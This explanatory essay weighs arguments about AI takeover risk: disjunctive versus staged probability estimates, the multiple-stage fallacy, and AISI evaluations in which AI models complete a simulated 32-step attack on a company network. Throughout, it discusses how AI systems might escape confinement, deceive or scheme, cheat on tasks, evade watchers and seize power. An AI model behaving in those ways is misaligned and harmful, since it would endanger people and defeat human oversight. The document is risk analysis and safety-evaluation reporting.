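Much of science does not give a program the instant, unlimited practice that Go does. Speed is less useful to an AI that has to wait for an experiment to finish. Even if Bensinger is right, his list shows only that an AI would soon be better than people at science. Someone predicting a takeover still has to explain what the AI would want and whether it could get it. Bensinger thinks AI disaster is disjunctive, citing Soares's view that many paths lead to disaster for each one that leads to a good outcome, but he does not regard this as decisive on its own. NASA, for example, launches rockets successfully most of the time, even though many things have to go right at once.

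### Predicting the end without the path

Critics often ask how an AI would take over, but Yudkowsky thinks that nobody needs to know this to predict that it would succeed. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagined a game between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to predict any of Kasparov's moves, but he could predict that Kasparov would win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the next turn but can be confident that they will get there.

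Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same distinction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" (*Resources for Introduction*). They think it is hard to predict when and how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but easy to predict that it would. The book tells a detailed story about an AI called Sable, but their conclusion does not depend on it. Jack Rabuck, whom Bensinger quotes, thought this distinction explained why Yudkowsky and interviewers often talk past each other. Interviewers ask him to predict the path, but he is arguing that most paths lead to the same place, which doesn't help predict which one the world will take.

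The examples work because we know a lot about the people in them. According to Yudkowsky, the passenger has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. Kasparov wants to win, plays by fixed rules and has beaten many grandmasters. To predict that AI would take over, we need similar knowledge about what the AI wants and how its abilities compare with those of its opponents, and Carlsmith's premises are largely about these two questions.

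Yudkowsky and Soares address what the AI would want only indirectly. Lawfare quotes their claim that a mind "being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want". They think it is practically impossible to predict which preferences it will end up with, so their prediction depends on instrumental convergence. If Thorstad's doubts about that idea are right, an AI that is able to take over may still be unlikely to try.

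Someone who is confident about where AI is heading should also be able to say what they expect to see in weaker systems, even if they can't foresee the path or describe the final plan. A doctor who expects an untreated infection to kill a patient, for example, can't predict the day of death but does expect a fever.

### Routes without a plan

In some routes, no AI has to plan anything. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual *decisive* risk, in which a single superintelligence whose influence reaches almost everything causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an *accumulative* risk. In accumulative risk, many different AI systems each damage some part of the economy, politics or the military, and the damage spreads through the links between these parts. These smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

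Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have given attackers a way into essential systems, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and order is harder to restore because people no longer trust their governments or the news. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

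The trigger is easy to replace, because a society this fragile might also collapse after a financial crash or a pandemic. But the other conditions are harder to meet, because the harms have to build up faster than people can repair them and recovery has to fail permanently. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but the world also recovered from it. She also considers the objection that such a process is too complex to predict. She agrees that it is complex, and says regulators should monitor for signs of it. She does not estimate how likely a collapse is. A collapse of this kind would also not be a takeover, since no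 AI gains control of anything.

A more recent essay covers a wider range of outcomes. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, asked in July 2026 what might have happened if the transition to advanced AI had gone very badly. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes five overlapping families of scenario:

- people use AI to cause a catastrophe;
- misaligned AI disempowers or harms humanity;
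- a few people use AI to concentrate power in their own hands;
- authoritarian countries gain power over democracies;
- a "hot mess" of many problems, none of them catastrophic alone, adds up to a disaster.

If things do go badly, he expects the hot mess, and he compares it to the First World War, which grew into a global conflict that nobody intended. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and an AI-assisted terrorist attack leads the US government to restrict new models to AI companies and national security. China begins a secret programme of its own, each side fears the other, and one eventually strikes first.

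Barak's families of scenarios show why blocking every route at once can be hard. Restricting access to powerful models may prevent misuse, but it also gives more power to the few people who still have access. Spreading the technology widely makes power less concentrated but may make misuse easier. Barak thinks some measures, such as better alignment and stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, would help in most of the scenarios.

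Barak is much less worried about a deliberate takeover. Current models often misunderstand instructions or cheat on a task, but he sees little sign of them covertly pursuing some unrelated goal. He can't rule out that this will change, but he expects to see warning signs if it does. He also calls himself an optimist and thinks the coming years will more likely than not be very good for humanity, which is consistent with his describing five ways things could go wrong.

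### What a list of routes can show

The number of routes on a list is a poor guide to the size of the risk. Ten routes with a 0.1% chance each can't add up to more than 1%, however they depend on each other, while a single route with a 30% chance makes the risk at least 30%. The number also depends on how finely the writer divides the routes. Sotala could have counted escape through manipulation and escape through a technical weakness as one route or two without changing the risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares existing lists of catastrophic AI risks and finds their categories "fairly subjective". Estimating the overall probability still requires estimating how likely the routes are and how much they overlap.

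Another objection is that the view can survive any criticism. If somebody shows that a takeover story would fail, its defenders can say that it was only an example and that a superintelligence would think of something better. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three are founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose work, according to their critics, will destroy the world. They accept that nobody can be expected to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they argue that a theory is impossible to test in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems.

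Barnett and colleagues object mostly to the argument about motives. When a chatbot behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its developers trained it to seem friendly, so its behaviour tells us little about its goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office, which is logically possible but not plausible without specific evidence. Readers on the EA Forum replied that some dangers may not appear until AI systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can be good evidence before then. That is a fair reply to a demand for direct observation, but the argument's premises still need support.

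Refuting one proposed route should make us more doubtful about the others if it was the most promising that anyone could find, but much less so if it was only an illustration. Computer security gives some support for changing our minds only a little. Sotala's chapter, which appeared in Polish in 2024 as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, begins with the *security mindset*, the habit of asking how a determined attacker could break a system. Engineers who fix one flaw do not conclude that the system is secure. But they have a long record of attackers finding further flaws, and there is no similar record of AI takeovers.

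Smaller contests could provide part of such a record. Researchers can confine a system, close every way out they can think of, and count how often it finds another. If systems kept failing to find one as they improved, that would weaken the claim that capable systems find unexpected routes.

Some versions of the view also make testable predictions. In Sotala's scenario, desperate AIs attack early and their attacks often fail, so a long period with many capable, competing systems and no such attempts would be evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues expect an intermediate period when AIs can resist control only in some circumstances and people can observe and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares's view is harder to test. They accept that engineers can try out ideas while an AI is still weak, but argue that the ideas must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone.

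## The charge that multiplying stages makes anything look unlikely, and the replies

People who think an AI would have many routes to power often distrust staged estimates such as Carlsmith's 5%, whatever the stages are. They argue that splitting almost any event into enough stages can make it look improbable, even if it later happens. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, with a forecast about Donald Trump as his main example.

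### Trump's six stages

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", described the stages Trump would have to get through. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, lists them: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the convention. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and six stages at 50% multiply to about 1.6%.

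By the time Yudkowsky criticised the forecast in a Facebook post, Trump had passed the first four stages and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Two more stages at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance. Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting probability might have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. He objected to assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still face even odds at each of the next two.

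Silver revised his estimate along the way, but not by enough. Morris (2016), who covered Silver's post-mortem for Fortune, reports that Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance of winning the nomination in early January 2016, before any state had voted. Silver explained that he had "acted like a pundit". The election forecaster Sam Wang agreed with him that the lack of a real statistical model was part of the problem. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) reports that Silver also thought his starting probability should have been 10 to 12%.

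One missed forecast is weak evidence against a method. Silver had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose campaigns failed, and six stages at 50% would have been a good forecast for either of them. Yudkowsky also picked the example after Trump had won most of the stages, and he admitted it was too late to register his disagreement in advance. The case is more useful for explaining the three faults he thinks such estimates usually have.

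### Failing to imagine the surprise

Yudkowsky suspects that Silver's later probabilities were not conditional on Trump having passed the earlier stages. Silver probably imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when he should have imagined a Trump who had just won a string of primaries.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of winning each stage, and a 90% chance that he is a weak one, with a 45% chance at each. His chance at the first stage is then 50%, as Silver said. But each win is evidence that he is strong, so his chance rises with each stage he wins.

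| Stage | 50% every time | Updating after each win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 62% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 5 | 50% | 79% |
| 6 | 50% | 86% |
| All six | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Last two, after winning four | 25% | 68% |

A forecaster with these beliefs would start at 8%, near the figure Silver later preferred, and after four wins would be close to the prediction markets. So a low starting estimate and a high later one can both be right.

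Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages tend not to do it fully. He says they change their minds a lot when something surprising happens, but leave most of their other beliefs as they were when they only imagine it happening. He gives no experimental evidence for this, but conditioning fully would be hard, because a person who assumes that Trump has won four stages has to ask what would explain it, and the explanation may be something they currently consider very unlikely.

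### Optional stages and middling numbers

Multiplying stages also gives too low a probability if one of them is optional. Arbital gives the convention as an example, because Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight, though Yudkowsky did not think this had much to do with Silver's mistake. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning a majority of delegates and, if he falls short, a 50% chance of winning a contested convention. His chance of being nominated is 75%, but multiplying the two stages as if he needed both would give 25%.

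The remaining fault is that people prefer probabilities near the middle. A commuter who gets to work on time 95% of the time could split the journey into ten stages, such as the alarm going off, the car starting and the bridge being open. A cautious person might give each stage 90%, which seems generous, but the chance of arriving on time would then be only 35%. With twenty stages, it would be 12%. To get the right answer with ten stages, they would have to average about 99.5% per stage, and few people are comfortable giving probabilities that high.

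Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this mistake, because they have learned that things they are 90% sure of often don't happen. The market price for Trump's last two stages implied about 90% for one and 80% for the other, and without a market such readers would have thought either number rash. But cautious estimates for every stage can produce an overconfident total, since a 1.6% chance of success is a 98.4% chance of failure. Someone who wants a low total also has a reason to list more stages.

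### Soares on powers of two

Soares made the same charge against the Carlsmith report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the event is. With six stages it tends towards 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and with three, 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's main argument has six premises and a version in an appendix has three, so Soares found it suspicious that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% fell between these two figures. The estimate is close to their geometric mean, 4.4%.

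This is a reason to look harder at Carlsmith's numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. His probabilities are not all about 50%; they range from 40% to 95%, with a geometric mean of 61%. Any event with a true probability of 5% has about the same geometric mean when split into six stages, so the mean can't be used to tell a careful estimate from a timid one.

Carlsmith's three-premise version also gives about 5%. If his answer depended on the number of stages, the shorter version should have given a higher figure. But he wrote both versions and could have made them agree, so this is not an independent test.

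Soares tried a similar test on himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which come to 77%. Then he quickly put numbers on all six and got 69%. He concluded that he was probably making the same mistake and that his real probability was higher than either figure. But using six stages instead of three lowered his estimate by only eight points, so most of the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5% has to come from different beliefs about AI and how people will respond to it. For instance, Soares thinks alignment is much harder than Carlsmith does, and he expects people to ignore any warnings they get.

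Soares recommends letting the probabilities of later stages become extremely high. If the first couple of surprising stages happen just as somebody listed them, that person's reasoning was probably sound, or some underlying cause is making all the stages more likely. The later stages should then be so likely that splitting them further would hardly lower the overall probability.

### The arithmetic and the numbers put into it

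One reply is that the chain rule is exact. If the conditional probabilities are right, their product is correct whether there are three or thirty. If the final estimate is too low, at least one of the probabilities is too low or the event can happen in a way the chain leaves out.

Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion. Arbital quotes him calling the approach "a doomed methodology" that he has never used and doesn't recommend. The three faults he identifies don't show that the method is doomed, because forecasters can correct them all, at least in principle, by re-estimating the later stages, adding missing routes and using numbers like 99% where the evidence supports them. He needs to show that people can't do this well enough in practice. He argues that even Silver couldn't make the method work, but that is again a single case.

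The same faults can also make an estimate too high. If three stages each have a 5% chance, the chance of all three is about 1 in 8,000. Someone who never gives a stage less than 30% would put it at 2.7%, which is more than 200 times too high. A preference for middling numbers pulls the estimate for n stages towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is too high for a very improbable event. A later stage can also be less likely if the earlier ones have happened, as when the success of a new technology leads governments to restrict it.

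In his reply to Soares's comments, Carlsmith said that some arguments really are conjunctive. He gave the example of a prediction that, next New Year's Day, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. It is right to consider each part of this prediction separately and multiply the probabilities, and a rule against using many stages would not help in assessing it. He thinks every argument has a "true conjunctiveness", and that the skill is in splitting it into as many parts as it really has.

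He also suggested that when several stages depend on the same thing, forecasters should make that thing a premise. For Trump, the premise might be that he is a very effective campaigner. A forecaster would estimate how likely that is, then allow separately for the chance that he wins even if he isn't. In the invented example above, the premise has a probability of 10%, and strong candidates account for 7.4 of the 8.1 percentage points. So it would make sense to put most of the effort into estimating that 10%, and much less into each of the six stages.

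Carlsmith thinks the case for AI risk has about three separate parts: people build advanced AI by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and humanity fails to deal with it. A person can reasonably be unsure about each for different reasons. The difficulty of alignment, for example, seems to have little to do with how soon the technology arrives. But he named some things that could link the premises, such as very fast AI progress or general human incompetence. He was also considering changing his probability for premise 5, because a world where AI can do a trillion dollars of damage may well be one where it can disempower everyone.

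Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive. He still thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low, partly because Carlsmith had not asked how many things humanity needs to get right to survive.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the many things that could go wrong and concluded that it probably wouldn't work. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman went through the charges one at a time in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

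His probabilities were conditional, as he had said in a footnote. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for instance, assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also tried to imagine the later stages properly, and gave a low probability to revival being too expensive because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap and powerful computers.

Kaufman left out alternative routes because he thought the only one that mattered was scanning the frozen brain and running it as a computer program. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are toxic. He conceded that his first version had relied too heavily on middling numbers. It had so many catch-all categories that cryonics had a 75% chance of failing for "other reasons", which he fixed in a later version. He denied looking for reasons to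 reject cryonics. He had wanted it to work, and had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

He agreed that it is hard to imagine a series of surprises as if they had really happened, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post worked through an example. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance of getting frozen and staying frozen without something going wrong. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become large and successful. People would then also be more likely to develop revival technology, so nearly all the later risks would shrink. The commenter didn't think Kaufman was necessarily far off, but doubted that anyone could make this adjustment for around 30 probabilities.

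Kaufman asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing, and offered one himself. Businesses routinely predict how many potential customers will buy something by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying. He says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can count how many people who reach one step go on to the next, which gives it the conditional probabilities directly. Nobody can count how many misaligned AIs go on to take over the world. The sales example shows that multiplication works with good numbers, but the dispute is about whether people can guess good numbers for events that have never happened.

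To settle that, someone would need to collect many staged forecasts of one-off events and check whether direct guesses about the same events were more accurate. Neither Kaufman nor Yudkowsky had such a collection.

### A ten-stage forecast

The longest chain with a detailed defence is about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the chance that, by 2043, AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and people have deployed it on a large scale. Each of their ten probabilities assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

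| Group | Steps | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms for AGI (60%); AGI learns faster than humans (40%) | 24% |
| Hardware | Costs below $25 an hour (16%); cheap, good robots (60%); massive growth in chips and power (46%) | 4.4% |
| No derailment | By regulation (70%), AI-caused delay (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) or depressions (95%) | 38% |
| All ten | | 0.4% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" admits that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and asks whether it has treated AGI fairly. It answers the charge of ignoring other routes by saying that its steps are general and don't assume any particular algorithm. It answers the charge of weak conditioning by listing the numbers it changed. In a world on its way to AGI, it expects companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, which makes AGI more likely.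 But it also expects more risk of war and regulation, because governments and workers would feel threatened.

So Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did more than promise to condition their estimates, but the order of their steps is still a problem. Much of the risk of war comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which they think would shut down most of the world's AI chip production. But the war step comes after a step in which chip production has already grown massively, and if it has, no war has shut it down. They note that it might make more sense to estimate chip production on the assumption that nothing derails it. Their total is fine if their 46% for chip production already makes that assumption, but if the 46% allows for war, they have counted the same risk twice.

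The forecast depends mainly on the cost of running AI, the supply of chips and robots, and the five ways that progress could be derailed. AI progress since 2023 is a good reason to raise the two software probabilities, but even if both were 100%, the overall probability would be only 1.7%.

None of this puts a limit on the risk of takeover. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that the cost of ordinary work is irrelevant if a superintelligence needs to do only one exceptional thing, such as design a weapon that kills everyone. An AI that costs far more than $25 an hour and has no robots would fail their test for transformative AGI but could still be dangerous.

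### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy when he arrived at 2.6%. In a passage Harms quotes, he agrees that people can make anything look improbable by combining many stages with "faux modesty" about each one. But he points out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply, and he says he explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He thinks his case is different from Silver's because Trump would probably get through the remaining stages if he got through the first three, whereas building a misaligned AI doesn't make it nearly certain that everyone dies.

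In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms answered that a person can say they are conditioning on the earlier stages without really doing it, and he supported this by looking at the reasons given for each number. The third stage is whether better alignment methods would work if ordinary training had failed. One of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism is that developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behaviour they want. But that is the ordinary training that this stage assumes has failed. The last stage is whether an AI could defeat humanity, and one reason for doubt is that it might need to run experiments that people would notice. But this stage assumes that people have already failed to notice the danger or failed to stop the AI.

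These objections are good because they identify particular arguments that Bentham's Bulldog isn't entitled to use at that point, but they don't apply to everything he says. He also hopes to catch a deceptive AI with lie detectors and traps, which could work even if ordinary training had failed. Harms replies that catching an AI scheming doesn't tell anyone how to fix it. A reader of the essay objected that Bentham's Bulldog had probably meant today's alignment methods in general, while Harms had criticised only one of them, and Harms accepted this. But the broader reading makes the double counting worse, because if more methods have failed at the second stage, fewer are left for the third.

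If Harms's objections raise the chance that better methods fail from 30% to 60%, and the chance that the AI can win from 80% to 95%, the total rises from 2.6% to 6.2%. That is more than double, but still far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, which would also require very different beliefs about the early stages.

Harms also objected to Bentham's Bulldog's remark that taking "the outside view on each step", roughly a general judgement that doesn't go into the details, leaves a lot of uncertainty. Harms imagined somebody using this view to estimate whether humanity will survive a century with superintelligent AI, treating each year as a stage. They know nothing in particular about 2093, so they give it a 99% chance of survival, assuming humanity has survived until then, and do the same for every other year. The chance of surviving all hundred years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, which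 makes the risk of doom 63%.

Nobody should believe this figure, because it comes from a vague feeling that 99% is high. Using 99.9% for each year would put the risk below 10%, and few people could say whether 99% or 99.9% feels right for 2093. Humanity's survival until 2092 would also be strong evidence that it had found a way to live safely with these systems, so the later years should be much safer than the early ones. In this example, splitting the outcome into stages makes doom look *more* likely, because survival requires every stage to succeed.

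Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog has also missed some routes, such as AI gradually outcompeting people, or a single dangerous system doing enormous damage even if most others were aligned. He also mentions deliberate misuse, but Bentham's Bulldog had already given that a separate probability of about 8%, and the 2.6% was only for misaligned AI.

Harms would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, things might turn out fine anyway. This avoids arbitrary divisions between alignment methods. A reader may accept a 70% chance of success at each of the two alignment stages but find the combined 91% too high. Soares's complaint still applies to Harms's two stages, since giving each 50% yields a 25% risk with no better justification. Using only two stages also makes it harder to see where Harms and Bentham's Bulldog disagree. Harms could find the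 double counting only because Bentham's Bulldog had set out his reasons stage by stage.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, had suspected the same fallacy when he debated Bentham's Bulldog for the episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). In a comment on Harms's essay, he wrote that he hadn't been able to pin down what was wrong with the stages the way Harms did.

### Whether missed routes or weak conditioning matters more

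The LessWrong user aront argued in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that critics of staged estimates usually emphasise the wrong fault, which is that the estimates leave out some routes to the outcome. In aront's view, the missing routes often add little to the total probability, and most plausible takeovers would involve all of Carlsmith's premises. The main exception aront could think of was premise 3, because humanity might lose control to a large network of individually aligned AI systems.

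Carlsmith's own numbers support this, since moderate changes to the conditional probabilities move his total by much more than the percentage point or two he allowed for other cases. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 60%, premise 4 from 65% to 80%, and premise 5 from 40% to 60% would increase the total from 5% to 14%.

aront gives two reasons why people set conditional probabilities too low. One is that the same hunch often affects several stages. Somebody who expects technology to advance smoothly will tend to think that alignment is manageable and also that a sudden takeover is unlikely. If alignment turned out to be very hard, that would be some evidence against the hunch, so they should become more worried about takeover as well. In practice, they may change their mind about alignment and leave the hunch alone.

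As an illustration, aront looked at the probabilities that reviewers of the Carlsmith report assigned to its premises. Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to do the same for others. aront warned against trusting this result much. The pattern could arise because a few hunches shaped all the numbers, so it doesn't show that the events themselves tend to happen together.

The other reason is that people usually estimate a risk like this because somebody else thinks it is high. A trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing on Thursday, despite having learned nothing about Boeing. Likewise, if several stages go as the pessimists predicted and the sceptic didn't, the sceptic should trust the pessimists more about the next stage, even without understanding why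 they were right.

aront backs this up with a theorem about *logical inductors*, which are mathematical models of an ideal reasoner. If a simple procedure produces a series of statements, and the reasoner assumes that all of them so far are true, its confidence in the next one approaches certainty as the series gets longer. But the theorem is about what happens eventually. It doesn't say how much anyone should learn from the first three or four stages of an argument about AI.

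How much a sceptic should learn when stages happen depends on which ones surprised him. Bentham's Bulldog and Yudkowsky both expect people to build superintelligent agents, so if people do, that gives little reason to trust one of them over the other. But Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is only a 9% chance that both ordinary training and better methods would fail to align such agents, while Yudkowsky expects them to fail. If both failed, Bentham's Bulldog would have good reason to take Yudkowsky's other predictions more seriously, including the prediction that the AI would win. He would have less reason to defer to Yudkowsky about whether governments would shut AI down after a near miss, since someone who is right about machine learning can still be wrong about politics.

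### Checking a staged estimate

A reader can look for these faults in any staged estimate, whether its total seems too low or too high:

1. Imagine that one stage fails and everything else goes ahead. If the outcome could still happen, the stage is optional, and the estimate needs an extra term for that route.
2. Before judging a late stage, write down the most likely reasons why the earlier ones came true. Then cross out any argument that assumes one of them didn't.
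3. Merge two neighbouring stages and estimate them together. Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 come to 26%, for example, and anyone who finds that much too low for the pair should change at least one of the two numbers.
4. Work out what it would take to reach a very different total. Six stages have to average 89% to give a 50% chance. If the only objection to such numbers is that they sound overconfident, the low total has little behind it, but specific evidence against one of the stages is a good reason to keep it.

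## Whether success at one step makes the next more likely

An AI that can break into a well-guarded computer network is probably also good at writing software, making money online and noticing when somebody is watching it. If one hidden factor, such as general ability, affects every step of a takeover plan, the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Needing many steps then lowers the AI's chance of success much less than it would if the steps were independent.

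### A model with one hidden factor

Suppose a plan has five steps and nobody knows how capable the AI is. There is a 50% chance that it is very capable and has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, and a 50% chance that it is weak and has a 30% chance at each step. Its average chance at each step is 60%, and multiplying five of these averages gives 8%. But the capable AI would complete the whole plan 59% of the time and the weak one 0.2% of the time, so the true chance of completing the plan is 30%.

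| Step | Chance that the AI is the capable kind, given success so far | Chance of success at this step | Chance of completing every step up to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |

The chance rises for the same reason as Trump's did after each win. The AI itself doesn't get any better as it goes along.

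In a model like this, multiplying the average chances of success at each step never overestimates the chance of succeeding at all of them. Each success makes the worlds where success is common more likely, so the chance at the next step is at least as high as its stand-alone average. The estimate is exact only if the hidden factor makes no difference. For two steps, it is too low by exactly the variance of the AI's chance of success across the possible worlds. Here the true figure is 45% and the estimate is 36%, so the variance is 9 percentage points.

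This result depends on two conditions. First, the factor must help with every step. Suppose a bold AI has a 90% chance of acquiring resources but only a 30% chance of staying hidden, a cautious AI has the reverse, and each kind is equally likely. The average is again 60% for each step, which multiplies to 36%, but either kind of AI has only a 27% chance of managing both. Second, for an AI of known ability, success at one step must not change the odds at the next. This condition would fail if defenders noticed the first step and prepared for the second.

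Adding steps lowers the chance of overall success even when the steps share a factor. With 20 steps instead of five, the true chance falls to 6%. That is more than a thousand times the 0.004% you get by multiplying the averages, but it is still small, because even the capable AI has a 10% chance of failing at each step.

Carlsmith's probabilities are already conditional, so the model gives no automatic reason to raise his 5%. Estimates made with an average case in mind are more likely to be too low. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack succeeds by multiplying together a conditional probability for each phase. They acknowledge that they neglect correlation between the phases and don't adjust the probabilities for the attackers' skill. Attackers who get through the first phase are likely to be more skilled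 than average, so an average attacker's chance of getting through the second phase probably underestimates theirs.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Nobody has data on takeover attempts, but researchers measure how AI models handle long chains of steps in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

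No model had completed the attack before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

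In July, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By then, the best US models had completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

| Test | Model | Average steps reached | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
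| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Late April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | not given | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so a result of 2 in 10 is compatible with a true completion rate from about 3% to 56%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. The later models clearly did better than Opus 4.6, but the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain.

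If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 95.1% chance of success at each step to complete 20% of its attempts, and 98.4% to complete 60%. A long chain is less reassuring than it looks partly because a small improvement at each step, here little more than three percentage points, can triple the completion rate.

The average number of steps gives a way to check whether the steps really are equal and independent. If each attempt ended at the first failure, the average would determine how many attempts reach the end. Three models have both figures from the same test:

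| Model | Average steps reached | Completions the average would predict | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 4.6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

All three completed fewer attempts than predicted, with four completions in total instead of about nine. Each shortfall could be chance, but all three are in the same direction. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts must have reached about step 18 on average. If every step were equally hard and 30% of attempts were completed, the unfinished ones would have reached only about step 12 on average.

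This looks more like a few hard steps than 32 equally hard ones. If three steps caused nearly all the failures, a 30% completion rate would mean a 67% chance of success at each. Some attempts may instead have failed because AISI limited how much text a model could process in each one. The models were still making progress when they reached the limit.

A further result from July fits the idea of hard steps. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the next step was too difficult for it or whether it was bad at keeping a long plan going. The distinction matters for takeover because an AI might need only one new skill to get past a single hard step, while weak planning would hurt it in every long plan.

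The figures show no sign of a hidden factor that varies between attempts by the same model. Such a factor would make some attempts go well throughout and others badly, which would produce more completions for a given average, but these three models had fewer.

The differences *between* models are much larger, and are clearest on a harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its last attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

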